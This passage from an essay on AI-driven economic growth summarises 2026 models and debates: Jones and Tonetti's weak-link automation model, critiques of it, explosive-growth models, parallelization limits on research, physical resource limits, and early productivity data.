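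People can change jobs, which raises the limit. If AI takes over all the thinking and the former thinkers are equally good at physical work, the amount of physical work doubles and output reaches 4 instead of 2. Output then stays at that level until there are more workers or better ways to do physical work.

### How much weak links slow growth

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) try to measure how much weak links have mattered in the United States. In their model, production needs a fixed set of tasks, and firms give each task to a machine or a person, whichever is cheaper. Firms automate a task when the two cost the same, so the gain comes only afterwards, as machines improve faster than people. Jones and Tonetti estimate that between 1950 and 2023, machines in US private business improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers did at their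 own tasks. If firms had automated no more tasks after 1950, the country would have lost at least 87% of its productivity growth since then, even with existing machines improving as fast as they did.

These estimates depend on a measurement that the two economists call "heroic". They asked ChatGPT which tasks firms had automated and when. According to its answers, machines did 33% of tasks in 1950 and 81% in 2023. If automation was half as fast, the minimum gap between machines and people shrinks from 3.6 points to 0.1.

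The evidence that weak links exist is firmer. Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times as productive. The share of US business income that goes to computers has fallen from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. If computing could easily replace other inputs, firms would have spent a growing share of their money on it as it became cheaper. Jones and Tonetti set the elasticity at 0.3, in line with a review of many studies of how easily machines replace workers.

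At that elasticity, unlimited free software would raise US output by less than 1%, because software makes up only about 2% of the economy. Jones and Tonetti also consider infinitely productive machines that do the half of all human work that someone could do remotely at a computer. They calculate that output would rise by just under 20%, with the displaced workers left idle. If those workers moved into the remaining jobs and did them equally well, the same formula would give a gain of about 48%.

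To simulate the future, Jones and Tonetti add a loop much like Karnofsky's. The economy spends part of its output on research, new ideas improve the machines, and the machines take over more tasks in production and research. In the March 2026 draft, if machines keep improving at the pace of private business as a whole, growth in income per person rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. If all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% by 2040 and income becomes infinite around 2060. This explosion requires machines to take over every task. If a few essential tasks always need people, growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people get better at their work.

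In the middle case of the slow simulation, the share of tasks that need people shrinks towards zero without reaching it, and growth rises slowly towards 19% a year. That long-run rate is 19 times the population growth rate, which Jones and Tonetti set at 1%. The same model therefore implies a far larger effect from a Duplicator, because it would multiply people, the input that holds the economy back.

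Jones and Tonetti's projections have changed with each draft. In January, they projected that output in 2060 would be 19% higher than under constant growth, and by March they had lowered that gain to 13%. In slides Jones presented in May, growth on the slow path is 2.6%, compared with 2.5% in the March draft, and growth on the fast path reaches 13%. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) dates that 13% growth rate to 2040 and gives the newer elasticity as 0.2. Jones and Tonetti issued another version in November. The fast path has changed much more than the slow one, which suggests that the prediction of decades of modest growth depends mainly on machines continuing to improve at their old pace.

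### Could AI remove the weak links sooner?

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) objected that the model in the January draft has only one stock of ideas, which improves machines across all tasks at once. Companies would have strong reasons to aim their research at the bottlenecks. If electricians were the last scarce workers, for example, a robot that could rewire an old building would be very valuable.

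Coey also proposed adding digital labour to the model as a third way to do each task, besides machines and people. The number of digital workers would grow with investment, much faster than the human workforce, and the model would come close to Karnofsky's loop. But digital workers relieve a shortage only in tasks they can do, so if they cannot rewire a building, adding more of them will not make electricians less scarce.

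Even where people remain necessary, AI might help scientists combine earlier discoveries and choose better experiments, which would raise the returns to research. It might also make human workers better at the bottleneck tasks, whereas Jones and Tonetti assume that either a machine or a person does each task alone. Coey did not build any of this into a working model, and conceded that "it takes a model to beat a model". The objections are good reasons to expect faster growth than Jones and Tonetti do, but they don't show how much faster.

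Bayesian Investor attributes nearly all of the disagreement to when robots will be able to do general work as well as a typical person. Jones and Tonetti think people will probably still be running kindergarten classes and sitting up with confused dementia patients several decades from now. Bayesian Investor expects machines to be better than people by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks growth requires, and expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. This forecast assumes that AI's rapid progress at computer tasks will extend to physical ones. Jones's slides give an example that suggests slower progress. Self-driving cars completed a desert race held by the US defence research agency in 2005, and more than 20 years later they are still spreading. The data behind Jones and Tonetti's model end between 2017 and 2023, though, which is too early to show much about recent AI.

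Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, find much faster growth in a model of several research sectors that help one another. In the technological loop, better AI software might help engineers design better chips, for instance, and better chips can run more AI researchers. In the economic loop, higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome the growing difficulty of finding ideas. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, where AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, the model reaches a singularity (infinite growth) within six years.

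Both models include research funded by rising output, so that feedback loop does not explain why one takes decades and the other takes years. A more important difference is that Davidson and colleagues model software research separately, so it can advance faster and then speed up other fields, while Jones and Tonetti use a single stock of ideas. Their assumptions about automation also differ. Jones and Tonetti infer its pace from the past, and in their model machines take over the last tasks slowly. Davidson and colleagues start from the point where AI already does all software research, and they find that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough. Jones and Tonetti also get explosive growth once the last weak link disappears, so the two groups mostly disagree about how soon that will happen.

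Demand could also hold growth back. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, expect AI's abilities to keep growing explosively but consider economic growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They think 4–5% is more reasonable, and note that 4.7% a year would double income in 15 years. Double-digit growth would require people to keep spending heavily on what machines make. If they spend their gains on land or other people's company instead, the automated share of the economy shrinks as its products become cheap. Someone must also be able to buy all the extra output. A Duplicator eases both problems, because copied people can keep others company and also earn wages and spend them. AI workers buy nothing for themselves, so demand depends on what their owners do with the income.

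### Dividing research among more minds

Even if copies could do every task, ten times as many researchers might not make discoveries ten times as fast. Suppose that 10% of a project consists of steps that must follow one another, and that any number of people can share the other 90%. With N researchers, the project runs

1 / (0.1 + 0.9/N)

times as fast as with one. Ten researchers finish 5.3 times as fast and a hundred finish 9.2 times as fast, but no number of copies can achieve more than a tenfold speed-up. Digital people could shorten the steps that consist of thinking by running faster, though they would still have to wait for cells to grow in a dish.

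In the usual equation for ideas, some work is duplicated, but each doubling of researchers still speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there are already. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, a report for Epoch AI, Trammell (2026) finds this implausible. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, build them and test them, probably over several rounds. A field can use only so much research effort at any given time, but better tools raise the limit. An accurate simulator would let engineers test many factory designs at once, and software that coordinates teams of AI agents lets more of them work on the same project.

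Whether growth explodes then depends on how fast these tools improve. If they keep up with the growing number of researchers, the loop works as in the usual models. If they fall behind the researchers but still improve faster than technology in general, the explosion comes later. If they improve only fast enough for ordinary exponential growth, automating research may raise the growth rate but not keep raising it indefinitely. Trammell thinks a lack of researchers has usually been the tighter limit, so past data are of little use in predicting which of these will happen.

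A drawback of copying people is that identical minds tend to have the same ideas. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. A thousand copies of Jennifer Doudna would share her training and blind spots until their careers diverged, so a laboratory would do better to copy several different scientists. Copies of today's AI models are even more alike, though developers may learn to make them more varied than any human team.

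Trammell thinks that automating research will probably produce a technological explosion, but argues that forecasts of its date leave out an important number, the group size at which extra AI agents start mostly repeating one another's work. Researchers could measure this by giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem for the same length of time.

### Land, energy and other physical limits

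Karnofsky accepts that physical limits would eventually stop the acceleration. Those limits are far above today's economy, but rapid doubling would reach them quickly. Humanity uses about 20 terawatts of power, while sunlight reaches the Earth at about 173,000 terawatts. If energy use doubled along with output, it would exceed that sunlight after about 13 doublings. This would take three centuries at today's pace, 13 years if the economy doubled every year, and little more than one year if it doubled every month. Greater efficiency would delay this somewhat, since halving the energy needed for each unit of output allows one more doubling.

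Scarcity could slow growth much earlier. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) notes that AI will not create more land or natural resources. In the ideas-loop model, growth stops accelerating if such fixed inputs earn about a third of income. Their share is now below 5%, but with weak links it would rise as other inputs grew. If the elasticity of substitution between natural resources and everything else were 0.5, the share would rise from 5% to a third once everything else had grown about 9.5-fold. Acceleration would then stop, with output less than seven times its present level.

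This calculation assumes that nobody finds ways to get more out of the same land and resources. In the past people did, through better crops, taller buildings and more efficient engines, which is why resources still take such a small share of income after two centuries of growth. An economy full of copied researchers would presumably put many of them to work on similar improvements.

### What the economic data for 2026 can show

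AI still does only part of the work in most jobs, so current statistics cannot show how an economy would grow if workers were easy to copy. They can indicate whether rapid growth has already begun, but total output is a poor guide to this because building a data centre adds to output whether or not its AI later makes anyone more productive.

Productivity is a better guide to what AI workers contribute. In an October Fortune article, *AI is everywhere except in the GDP numbers*, Messer (2026) observed that the AI boom did not yet show in the productivity data. Messer expected no clear gain until companies stop using AI to cut costs and start using it to build. Electricity and computers had similar delays, each taking about 50 years to change the economy, according to Jones's slides.

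The missing gain fits Jones and Tonetti's slow simulation better than their fast one, in which growth starts at 4.2% a year in 2020. It does not count against Davidson and colleagues, because their six-year period starts only when AI does all software research. The share of income that goes to machines and other capital may eventually be more informative. In Jones and Tonetti's model, this share rises to 100% if machines take over every task and falls towards zero if some tasks always need people. In US private business, the share rose from 33% in 2000 to 42% in 2023, mostly before today's AI could have had much effect.
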